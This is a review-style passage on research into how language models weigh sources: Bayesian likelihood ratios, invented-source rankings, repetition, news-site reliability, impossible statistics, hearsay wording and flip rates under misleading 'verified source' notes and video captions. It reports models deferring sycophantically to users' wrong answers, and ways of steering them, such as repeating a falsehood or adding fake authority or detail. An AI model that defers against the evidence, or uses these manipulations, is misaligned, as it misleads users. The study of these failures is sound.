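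A model that has already judged the content of a claim should usually apply a smaller ratio. Even when Huang and colleagues withheld the channel names, the eight models they tested were worse at spotting false claims from organisation accounts than from unverified ones. Organisations therefore seem to account for more than 6% of the false claims that sound plausible to a model. If a claim sounds plausible, the organisation's name should multiply the odds that it is true by less than 3, but six false videos from organisations are too few to estimate how much less.

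Models also have some ability to tell which channels deserve trust. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL only the channel names and asked whether each was reliable. GPT-4o rated 28.8% of the names in the true set and 2.25% of those in the false set as reliable, and Qwen2.5-VL rated 19.2% and 1.12% as reliable. The false-set figures amount to one or two channels, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gap is still wide. In this sample, a model would have been right to give extra credit to the names rated reliable. The researchers' selection of true videos may have widened the gap by favouring channels with official-sounding names.

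### The same wrong answer from different sources

If models weigh sources, the same claim should sway them more when a better source makes it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on four GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a standard textbook or several independent sources in agreement. In another version, a lookup tool that the model had called returned the wrong answer.

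The models changed some answers in response to every type of source. They did so far more often for apparently credible sources than for the user, and more often for the user than for a friend or another person without credentials. Answers from the lookup tool were particularly influential, but most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had given the answer. Such a report is weaker evidence than a result the model obtained itself, because a user can misremember or invent it.

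The researchers also described a source by its record alone, as being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. Probability theory gives the same order, and it also indicates how large the effect should be. Suppose a question has *k* options and a source is right with probability *p*, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If the endorsed option is correct, the source names it with probability *p*. If a different option is correct, the source names the endorsed one with probability (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

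likelihood ratio = *p*(*k* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to a question with ten options. It assumes that the model divides its probability between its own answer and the one the source endorses.

| Source's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the source's answer if the model was 95% sure of its own | Belief in the source's answer if the model was 70% sure of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
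| 20% | 2.25 | 11% | 49% |
| 50% | 9 | 32% | 79% |
| 90% | 81 | 81% | 97% |

A model that is 95% sure of its answer should switch only for the source with the 90% record, while one that is 70% sure should also switch for the source that is right half the time. Even the source that is usually wrong provides some evidence for its answer, because a random guess among ten options would be right only 10% of the time. With only two options, the same source would have a ratio of 0.25, so its endorsement would be a reason to pick the other answer.

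Shapira and colleagues' results show that the models respond to a source's reliability in the right direction, but not that they respond by the right amount. Judging the amount would require knowing how sure a model was beforehand and how informative the source is, and the researchers point out that both are usually unknown in conversation. They use Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, as a standard for judging a change of answer, without assuming that models follow it.

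Models might also agree with a claim to please the user, without treating it as evidence. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended solely on factual accuracy. A user's wrong belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. Separate checks confirmed that the models could identify who would receive the response and use that information when it affected their score. Seeking the user's immediate approval therefore does not seem to explain the deference. Training on human approval could still have caused it, if the models learned a habit of agreement that persists when the user will not see the answer.

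### Weights that support both good and bad updates

The editing experiment is evidence that following a mistaken user and accepting a good correction partly share a basis inside the models. Shapira and colleagues took 512 conversations in which the model had given in to a user. For each eligible weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set the weight to zero. The estimate was −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where ℓ is a loss that rises as the model's reply becomes less probable. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary replies, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates to zero.

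On new questions in the original wording, the targeted edit reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size in the same parts of the network left the rate at 57.4%, which suggests that the reduction depended on which weights were edited.

The researchers measured a claim's effect as the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model gives an answer. On this scale, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio means adding the ratio's logarithm. The table gives the average shift towards the asserted answer. In the "helpful" cases the model was initially wrong and the asserted answer was right, and in the "harmful" cases the reverse was true.

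| Model | Who asserted the answer | Helpful: before edit | Helpful: after edit | Harmful: before edit | Harmful: after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | User | 5.91 | 2.95 | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | User | 19.06 | 13.29 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, the edit cut the effect of a reliable source by 53% when the source was right and by 40% when it was wrong, so it weakened useful corrections more than harmful ones. In Qwen, the cuts were 25% and 36%, so the edit weakened harmful corrections more, but it still weakened both.

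The researchers then repeated the selection of weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions in the prompts. This time, 39% of the 1,000 selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples recovered 85% of the weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while a selection based on ordinary factual recall recovered about 1%. The two kinds of updating therefore rely on some of the same weights, though far from all. Shapira and colleagues conclude that efforts to reduce sycophancy could also make models less responsive to good information.

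The same measurements suggest that Llama was poor at weighing sources. Before the edit, a user's unsupported opinion shifted it towards a wrong answer by 5.59 in log-odds, almost as far as the 6.49 for a source described as reliable. On a four-option question, a source that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 27, or about 3.3 in log-odds. Both of Llama's shifts were well above that, and Qwen's were several times larger than Llama's. Raw output probabilities can exaggerate how sure a model is, so the absolute sizes are an unreliable measure of overreaction. The small difference between the user and the reliable source is better evidence of poor weighing. However, these are small models from 2024, and the frontier models in the behavioural tests distinguished much more clearly between users and reliable sources.

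### How models rank sources when they know nothing else

Shapira and colleagues used questions that models could often answer from their own knowledge. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied what models do when they must rely on their sources alone. They wrote conflicting records about invented people, buildings, products and other things. One pair of tables described a small business owner named Sarah Kim identically except for her date of birth, which was 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs from 373 entities and asked models which of the two values was correct.

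The sources were also invented, and included government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers whose names combined American naming patterns with fictional towns, people with ordinary names, and social media handles made from random words and digits. No model could have learned a particular source's record in training, so any preference had to come from the type of source or from details in its name. The researchers tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All are older than the models in Shapira and colleagues' behavioural tests.

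To measure the effect of a source, the researchers compared the probability that a model gave to an answer with and without the source names:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a 55% probability when neither table has a source. If that rises to 80% when the 1986 table comes from the registry and the 1987 table from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry on this question is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% corrects for any tendency to favour the 1986 date for other reasons. Many of the models also favoured the first or second table regardless of its contents, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They then averaged the preference over all the pairs.

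All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users. The models' rankings were largely similar (Kendall's W = 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings). Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals always favoured government over individuals.

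A careful reader would choose this ranking for a date of birth, since registries keep birth records and random social media users do not. The researchers matched the government agency to the type of entity, which gave it relevant knowledge in many cases. The agency's advantage is less obvious for some other details in the tables, such as a person's hair colour or political affiliation.

The models' responses were less sensible when there was no good basis for an answer. With two contradictory tables and no sources, the best response is that the question cannot be answered. When the researchers added that option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half. Adding sources should have made the models less likely to abstain, but the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 became about 10 percentage points more likely to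 do so. Eleven models still ranked the sources in the same order as they had without the extra option.

#### Followers, titles and what models report about their preferences

The researchers also varied the apparent popularity of a source. One social media user might have fewer than 100 followers and the other between 1,000 and 999,999, while one newspaper might have a circulation below 5,000 and the other at least 25,000. Every model tended to favour the more popular source. To check whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the newspapers' circulation figures as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

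A large following can be weak evidence of reliability. In the FakeSV videos that Li and colleagues analysed, publishers of real news had more followers than publishers of fake news. But people also follow accounts for entertainment or shared politics, and accounts can buy followers. How much weight a follower count deserves depends on how often these things happen, which an experiment with invented users cannot measure.

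Personal characteristics had only small effects, with most models slightly favouring people with academic titles, women and older people. A weak response to titles is reasonable here, because a doctorate does not help anyone know when a stranger was born. Mammen and colleagues found much stronger effects of professional rank on medical exam questions, where a physician's knowledge is relevant. These results are consistent with models adjusting the weight of a title to the subject, but they do not prove it, because the two studies used different models and methods.

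Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting tables. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour for 15 contrasts between sources in 13 models, giving 195 cases. In 139 cases the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases it was significantly reversed. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving a conflict but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models' stated preferences also agreed with one another more than their behaviour did. Testing how a source affects a model is therefore more reliable than asking the model about it, as is also the case with people and badges.

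### When repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues found that they could reverse language models' preference for registries over random usernames by pasting in the same table twice, even though that preference looks like sound reasoning. They gave the government's version of a fact once and supported the conflicting social media version in three ways. The gap in the table is the average percentage-point change in source preference that each kind of extra support caused.

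| Support for the social media version | Users named | Copies of the table | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named above a single copy | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the copy repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

All 13 models came to prefer the social media version whenever the table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government version when two users shared a single table.

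A careful reader would give weight to a second independent source but not to repetition. Suppose a registry gives the right date 90% of the time and a social media user 70% of the time, and they give different dates, one of which must be correct. If neither date is more likely at the outset, the user's date has a 21% chance of being correct. A second user who independently gives the same date raises that to 38%, whether the two names appear above one table or two. Showing the first user's table again should leave the chance at 21%, because it adds no new information. In the experiment, however, repetition alone caused a gap of 30 points, and attributing the second copy to a different user added only about 4 more.

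Repetition had a greater effect when neither version had a source than when the models had source names to consider, so it did not entirely erase the source's influence. But the models mostly favored repeated claims without a source over a single claim with one, reversing their usual preference for attributed information. People have a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect, and rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

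These results challenge the claim that these models were weighing sources, but not the principle that a reasoner should. Weighing sources includes keeping track of whether two passages come from the same person, and a model can fail to do this even if it ranks government above social media in simple comparisons. The failure also makes the models easy to manipulate, since publishing a falsehood on many pages takes less effort than acquiring a good reputation. Schuster and colleagues compare this weakness with a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that Russian propaganda from a Moscow-based network had reached Western AI tools.

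The experiment may exaggerate the problem for current systems. The researchers measured the probabilities of the answer letters, so the models could not reason in writing, which might have helped them identify the duplicate. Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but did not remove it in most cases, and fine-tuning one small model reduced it much further. Real search results are harder to assess than exact copies. Ten websites may carry the same story in different words because each checked it or because nine rewrote the tenth, and the text alone may not show which.

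### When the institution is wrong

A model that always put government first would go wrong even if it counted every source only once. Schuster and colleagues say their ranking describes what models do and is not a recommendation. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists and private interests can capture an institution. They add that institutions often reproduce society's inequalities, so members of a marginalised group may be more credible than the official account but less likely to be heard.

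Their example of an individual who deserved more trust than an institution comes from one of the earliest experiments on source credibility, which Hovland and Weiss published in 1951. American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that ranked newspapers above individuals would have favoured *Pravda*. The participants could judge better than this rule because they knew something about both sources and the subject, whereas the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments were given only invented names.

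The likelihood ratio of 3 for organisation accounts on Douyin has the same limitation. It is an average over food safety agencies, state broadcasters and charities, and over everything they post. If a ministry would deny an accident at one of its own plants whether or not it had happened, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. A report of an accident from a plant worker with an unverified account and forty followers could be much better evidence, if workers there rarely report accidents that did not occur.

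## The view that models follow the look of a source and not its reliability

Several researchers argue that the source cues that most influence language models are a source's fame, the wording of its claim and the amount of technical detail that comes with it. They think models make little use of knowledge about the particular source, such as how often its past statements turned out to be true. A reader needs this knowledge to decide which ministry to believe, because knowing that ministries are usually right does not distinguish one from another.

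A model could give sources the right amount of weight on average and still believe the wrong ones, so this complaint differs from the charge that models defer too much.

The view is plausible because, in the text that models learn from, sources that look reliable usually are. Pradhan and Goley (2026) point out in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that published statistics are almost always consistent with one another. A model can therefore predict such text well by learning what careful analysis sounds like, and it gains little by learning to check the numbers. This habit becomes harmful when someone presents made-up numbers in the same style.

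### Real news sites and numerical questions

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give more weight to reliable news sites than to unreliable ones. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model what a named site had answered and asked what its answer was now. They made up the site's answer by multiplying the true value by a third, a half, one, two or three, so most of the claims were false.

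The 132 sites were real. Half had high reliability scores and half had low ones, with equal numbers of obscure, moderately popular and very popular sites in each half. The scores came from an earlier project that combined several organisations' ratings, which largely agreed with one another. The researchers varied the sites independently of the claims so they could measure separately how models responded to a site's reliability and to a claim's accuracy.

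Source discernment is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how much the model changes its answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Suppose a model first estimates the average depth of the ocean at 11,800 feet. A reliable site then gives 12,100, and the model changes its answer to 12,000. In a separate conversation, an unreliable site gives 10,800, and the model changes its answer to 11,700. The answer changed by 200 feet for the reliable site and 100 for the unreliable one, and a larger change for the more reliable site raises source discernment.

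Truth discernment replaces reliability with the improvement that a claim offers:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose a model gives the number of countries in Africa as 50, when the true number is 54. The model's error is 4, so a site that gives 53 offers an improvement of 4 − 1 = 3, while one that gives 40 offers 4 − 14 = −10. A model with good truth discernment changes its answer more when shown 53 than when shown 40. A third measure, correct defence, is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when a site contradicts them.

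Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, all of them older than today's leading ones.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
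| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |

No model's source discernment exceeded 0.06. The researchers also compared pairs of trials that shared a question and a multiplier but named different sites. The more reliable site won 51 or 52% of these comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

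How far the models moved had an overall correlation of 0.07 with a news site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The researchers suspect that models learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. But popularity accounts for only about half of one per cent of the variation, so these figures are better evidence that the models barely distinguished between news sites than that they followed the famous ones.

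Newer and larger models generally did better on truth discernment but showed no consistent gain on source discernment. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. The researchers argue that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a number is plausible, but judging a site requires knowing about that site.

### What the low scores may conceal

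The task may account for some of the low source discernment. A model that is sure of an answer should keep it whichever site disagrees, and in 48% of trials the models did not change their answers at all. When both sites in a pair moved the model equally, the researchers counted the tie as half a win for the reliable site. If half of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the reliable site won 54% of the remaining pairs. If 80% were ties, it would have won 60%. The models could therefore have been somewhat better at telling sites apart than the headline figures suggest, though still not good at it.

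Many of the claims were also far from the truth. If someone reports that a respected newspaper put the number of African countries at 162, they have most likely misquoted it. A sensible model would ignore the claim, which would lower its score for source discernment.

Zero is also a misleading baseline for truth discernment. If a model starts at 50 and fully accepts a good claim of 53, its answer changes by 3. If it moves only halfway towards a worse claim of 40, its answer changes by 5, so the measure counts this as a larger response to the worse claim. A model that accepted every claim in full would usually score below zero, because wilder claims tend to be further from its initial answer. GPT-5's score of 0.22 therefore shows better discernment than a comparison with zero suggests.

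The models had some information about the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for reliability ratings, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores. The same prompt told the models to change their answers more for reliable sites, but the changes had a correlation of only 0.09 with the expert scores, compared with 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models' limited information about the sites and their failure to apply it both seem to have contributed to the low correlation with the expert scores.

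#### Claims framed as verified or retrieved

The phrase "said the answer is" might have sounded like hearsay, which a model could reasonably discount regardless of the site. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. One told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer, and the other presented the claim as a search result. Neither prompt significantly changed source discernment. In GPT-4.1-mini, discernment went from 0.029 to 0.037 with the "verified" prompt and 0.034 with the search result. In GPT-5-mini, it went from 0.023 to 0.014 and 0.002, respectively. With 2,000 trials for each prompt and model, the margin of error was about ±0.04, so a small effect remains possible.

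In this prompt, "verified" meant that the site had really made the claim, not that a platform had verified an account. The null result is also compatible with Kumar and Chopra's finding that an unnamed "verified source" overturned many correct answers. Source discernment compares one site with another, so it would not change if the word "verified" made a model follow every site more closely.

#### What users want

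To check whether people care about these measures, the researchers surveyed 299 American chatbot users, with quotas for age and sex. Participants read each principle with an example and rated their agreement from 1 to 9. The principle that a chatbot should change its answer more for reliable sources scored 8.1 on average, and 83% said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke this rule. Truth discernment scored 7.9 and correct defence 7.6.

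The examples told participants which answer was correct, information a chatbot would not have. Agreement with the last two principles therefore shows what results people want, but does not give a model a rule it could follow. It is fairer to expect source discernment, because a model can have information about a site's reputation before it is clear whether a particular claim is true.

### Impossible statistics

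Pradhan and Goley studied a different surface feature, the technical detail given with a claim. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked each for a single estimate. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In the investment scenario, a senior partner, a bank, an analyst and a client company each gave a figure for the share of customers that a technology firm keeps.

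The researchers varied what the analyst wrote in support of the same figure. In the barest version, the analyst simply reported 75%. Another version described 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts. A third added a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78%, and a fourth replaced it with an interval of 74.97 to 75.03%, which is impossible. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

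A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

In a marketing scenario, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003, which was too small for the experiment described. There are 3,432 ways to divide the experiment's 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test based on those divisions cannot give a p-value below about 0.0003. In a public health scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between data sources too noisy to agree so closely.

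When the models saw the analyst's message alone and had instructions to review its statistics, they often named the exact flaw. They also criticised every valid message, so their readiness to object shows little, and naming the flaw is the more informative result. In the chat, Pradhan and Goley measured how far an estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst:

reliance = (estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

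If the others average 46% and the analyst says 75%, an estimate of 67% gives a reliance of 21/29, or 0.72. When the analyst stood alone, Sonnet 4.5's reliance averaged 0.72 across the three scenarios with valid statistics and 0.64 with impossible ones. The corresponding averages were 0.68 and 0.67 for Opus 4.5, and 0.58 and 0.48 for GPT-5.4. Across all six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

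The results differ greatly between scenarios, which the average does not show. The researchers also estimated each source's share of the total influence on the model's answer, where 25% would mean equal influence. The table shows these estimates averaged over the six models.

| Scenario | Models named the flaw when they saw the message alone | Analyst's share: figure only | Analyst's share: method described | Analyst's share: method and valid statistics | Analyst's share: method and impossible statistics |
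|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 99% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Marketing | 8% | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health | 78% | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The models did discount the flawed statistics in the investment scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see. Compared with a described method, impossible statistics raised the analyst's share by 5 percentage points and valid ones by 18. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the impossible interval no extra weight. In the marketing scenario, the models rarely recognised the flaw even when they saw the message alone, so their mistake in the chat came mostly from failing to detect it. The public health scenario best supports the researchers' conclusion. Five of the six models named the flaw at least 75% of the time when they saw the message alone, yet in the chat all six gave the impossible correlation more influence than the valid one.

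The models' written reasoning also supports this view. In the investment scenario, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those. OLMo-3.1 raised the possibility of "p-hacking", meaning repeated analysis until a result looks significant, and then adopted the analyst's 75% in full. Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable, since an estimate from 2,400 accounts may still be better than a partner's impression even if someone mistyped the interval. Opus 4.5's reasoning is harder to defend in one case, where it flagged the correlation of 0.97 as a possible sign of a badly fitted model and later cited the same number in the analyst's favour.

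The effect of technical language on the models depended on its substance. When the analyst described a real statistical method that was wrong for the task, the models gave the message little more weight than one containing only a figure. They therefore responded to whether the method suited the question, but they often failed to check whether the numbers were possible.

The comparison between reading a message alone and reading it in a chat is weakened because the instructions also differed, with one task asking for faults and the other for an estimate. Pradhan and Goley added an instruction to check the statistics in the chat, but this generally made models warier of valid statistics as well, so the instruction alone does not seem to explain the failure.

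They also examined activations in Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1, using directions calculated from differences in average activations, much as Kumar and Chopra did. A direction that separated suitable from unsuitable methods in one scenario also worked in the others, with an area under the curve of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A direction for valid and impossible numbers scored 0.52 and 0.56 in the chat, close to chance. With only the message as input, it scored 0.87 and 0.88. These two figures overstate how well the direction carried over, because the researchers also counted cases where it separated the messages but labelled them the wrong way round.

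Technical detail mattered far more in this experiment than the speaker's standing. Describing a method with statistics raised reliance on the analyst by 0.445. Cues to the partner's seniority, such as mentioning an investment committee meeting, barely changed it, and disclosing conflicts of interest changed it by 0.018. Mammen and colleagues found large effects of professional rank, but they stated the rank outright and gave the model no other reason to accept the answer. In the workplace chat, the senior person offered only an impression while the analyst described a study, so preferring the analyst was sensible.

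### "Someone said that"

The wording around a claim can also indicate how much to trust it. Linguists have long noted that someone who says "she knows that the bridge is closed" is committed to the bridge being closed, while someone who says "she said that the bridge is closed" is not. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested a related contrast, without the verb "knows", by introducing the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

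Each item described an everyday scene and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. In separate conversations, the model estimated this probability with and without an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Jhang used up to 240 scenes and tested 15 set-ups, including the recent models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the models "learned" the extra sentence, their estimates moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average.

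The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. The reduction was 5.4 points on a movement of 25.3 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and 3.1 points on a movement of 22.0 in Sonnet 5.5. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor Qwen3.5-4B showed a clear reduction.

Hearsay also made movement in the wrong direction more common in all seven set-ups where Jhang compared the two wordings. In Sonnet 5.5 the rate rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. In a scene with two college football players, Gemma-4-26B rated a statement about them 80% likely. The rating fell to 0% when the model "learned" that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when someone said so. The model seems to have dismissed an absurd rumour, which is reasonable, but the rumour gave it no obvious reason to become more confident.

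Responding to this wording is reasonable. A careful reader would also adjust an estimate less after "someone said" than after "you learned", because only the second presents the sentence as true. The experiment cannot show whether the models discounted hearsay enough, because the materials specify only which way an estimate should move. It also named no sources, so it cannot show whether a model would trust a reporter with a good record more than an anonymous "someone".

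### Ranking types of source and ranking outlets

Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no consistent preferences, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models mostly ranked institutions above individuals.

The two experiments may have tested different abilities. Schuster and colleagues invented their sources, so a model had only the names to judge by, and those are enough to tell a civil registry from a random username. All 132 sources in the other study were news sites. To rank them by reliability, a model must know each site's reputation and apply it. A model that has learned only that newspapers are more trustworthy than strangers could do the first task but not the second.

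But the tasks also differed in other ways, which suggests another explanation. Schuster and colleagues' models had no prior answers and received two conflicting sources side by side, whereas the models in the news site study could often answer already and received one site at a time. They might have ranked the same sites well if they had needed to choose between them. Shapira and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since newer models in their study followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

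An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the invented facts and conflicting tables but attributing them to pairs of real news sites that are equally popular and differ in reliability. The 132 sites include 22 reliable and 22 unreliable sites at each of three levels of popularity, which makes 1,452 pairs. Models should choose almost at random if they only recognise types of source, but favour the reliable site if the original task concealed their ability to judge reliability.

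The researchers should also show the model the same tables one at a time, after it has given a first guess, to test whether seeing both sites together affects the result. In a separate conversation, they could ask the model to rate the sites' reliability. If the model shows no preference between the sites, its ratings would indicate whether it doesn't know which is more reliable or knows but doesn't use that knowledge.

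Another set of pairs would test the influence of appearance directly by matching poorly rated sites that have official-sounding names against well-rated sites that have plain ones. A model that follows appearance rather than reliability should choose the poorly rated sites.

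## How model families differ

Any such experiment would need several models, because averages hide large differences between them. The evidence mostly suggests that a model's maker doesn't predict how it will respond, so a developer who wants a careful fact-checker can't simply pick a company. Two models from one company can respond very differently to the same cue, and one model can look cautious in one test and credulous in another.

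### Resistance to a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra's trivia test includes two models from each of three companies, so models from the same company can be compared. The flip rate is the share of a model's correct answers that it changed after the misleading note.

| Maker | Model | Wrong without the note | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Google | Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
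| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| xAI | Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |

Google made both the most resistant model and one that changed more than three fifths of its correct answers. The closed commercial models from Google and OpenAI resisted better than the same companies' small open models, but Grok-4.20, which is also closed, had the highest flip rate of all. Knowledge doesn't explain the pattern either, since Grok-4.20 flipped almost twice as often as GPT-5.4 even though the two made about equally few mistakes without the note.

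Gemini's low flip rate could in principle be an artefact, because the researchers' software could classify only about 77% of its answers. But even if every unclassified answer after the misleading note were a flip, the rate would be about 31%, still lower than any other model's. The share of unclassified answers was also the same with and without the note, so the note does not seem to have made Gemini's answers vaguer.

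OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.1 have almost identical flip rates but differ internally. Kumar and Chopra took a direction fitted to source endorsements and added it to the models' activations while they answered questions with no source in the prompt. At the strongest setting for each model, OLMo-3.1 lost 58.8% of its correct answers and OLMo-2 lost 19.0%. Two versions of a model can therefore have the same flip rate for partly different reasons.

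### Misleading text on videos

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualTrust*, tested how eleven models respond to misleading text on a video. Each of their 5,063 cases has a multiple-choice question about something visible, such as whether an attempt succeeds, and three versions of the same video: one with no added text, one with an accurate caption, and one with a caption that changes a single fact. Before writing either caption, the researchers chose which wrong answer the misleading one would support. The flip rate is the share of answers that were correct without a caption and switched to that wrong answer with the misleading caption.

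| Model | Accuracy with no caption | Accuracy with misleading caption | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 91.3% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92.8% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1% | 50.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 92.7% | 48.6% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.6% | 38.2% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.9% | 47.3% | 44.9% |
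| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 92.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 90.9% | 70.9% | 23.4% |

Higher accuracy did not reliably come with a lower flip rate. The largest open Qwen3.5 model has more than forty times as many parameters as the smallest and was four points more accurate, but its flip rate was only two points lower. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without captions but flipped twice as often as Gemini-3.1-Pro. Across the eleven models, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.32, and it shrinks to −0.06 without Gemma-4-26B.

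The two Gemini models outperformed the others, but part of their lead may come from better video input, because Zhu and colleagues processed the videos for each model in the way its maker recommends. The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. Average flip rates ranged from 7.7% for questions about a video's overall subject to 72.1% for questions about whether an event happened or succeeded.

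When models failed, they failed in similar ways. The researchers read 600 samples of written reasoning from Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Where the answer flipped, 75 to 100% of each model's samples cited the caption as evidence, compared with 4 to 5% where the answer stayed correct. Some of the flipped samples acknowledged that the picture contradicted the caption, but 86% of those explained the contradiction away.

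The captions had no author or badge, so these results concern unsigned claims and not accounts. They are still useful for judging whether resistance is a stable trait, because three of the models also took the trivia test:

| Model | Flip rate: "verified source" in trivia | Flip rate: caption on a video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 52.7% |

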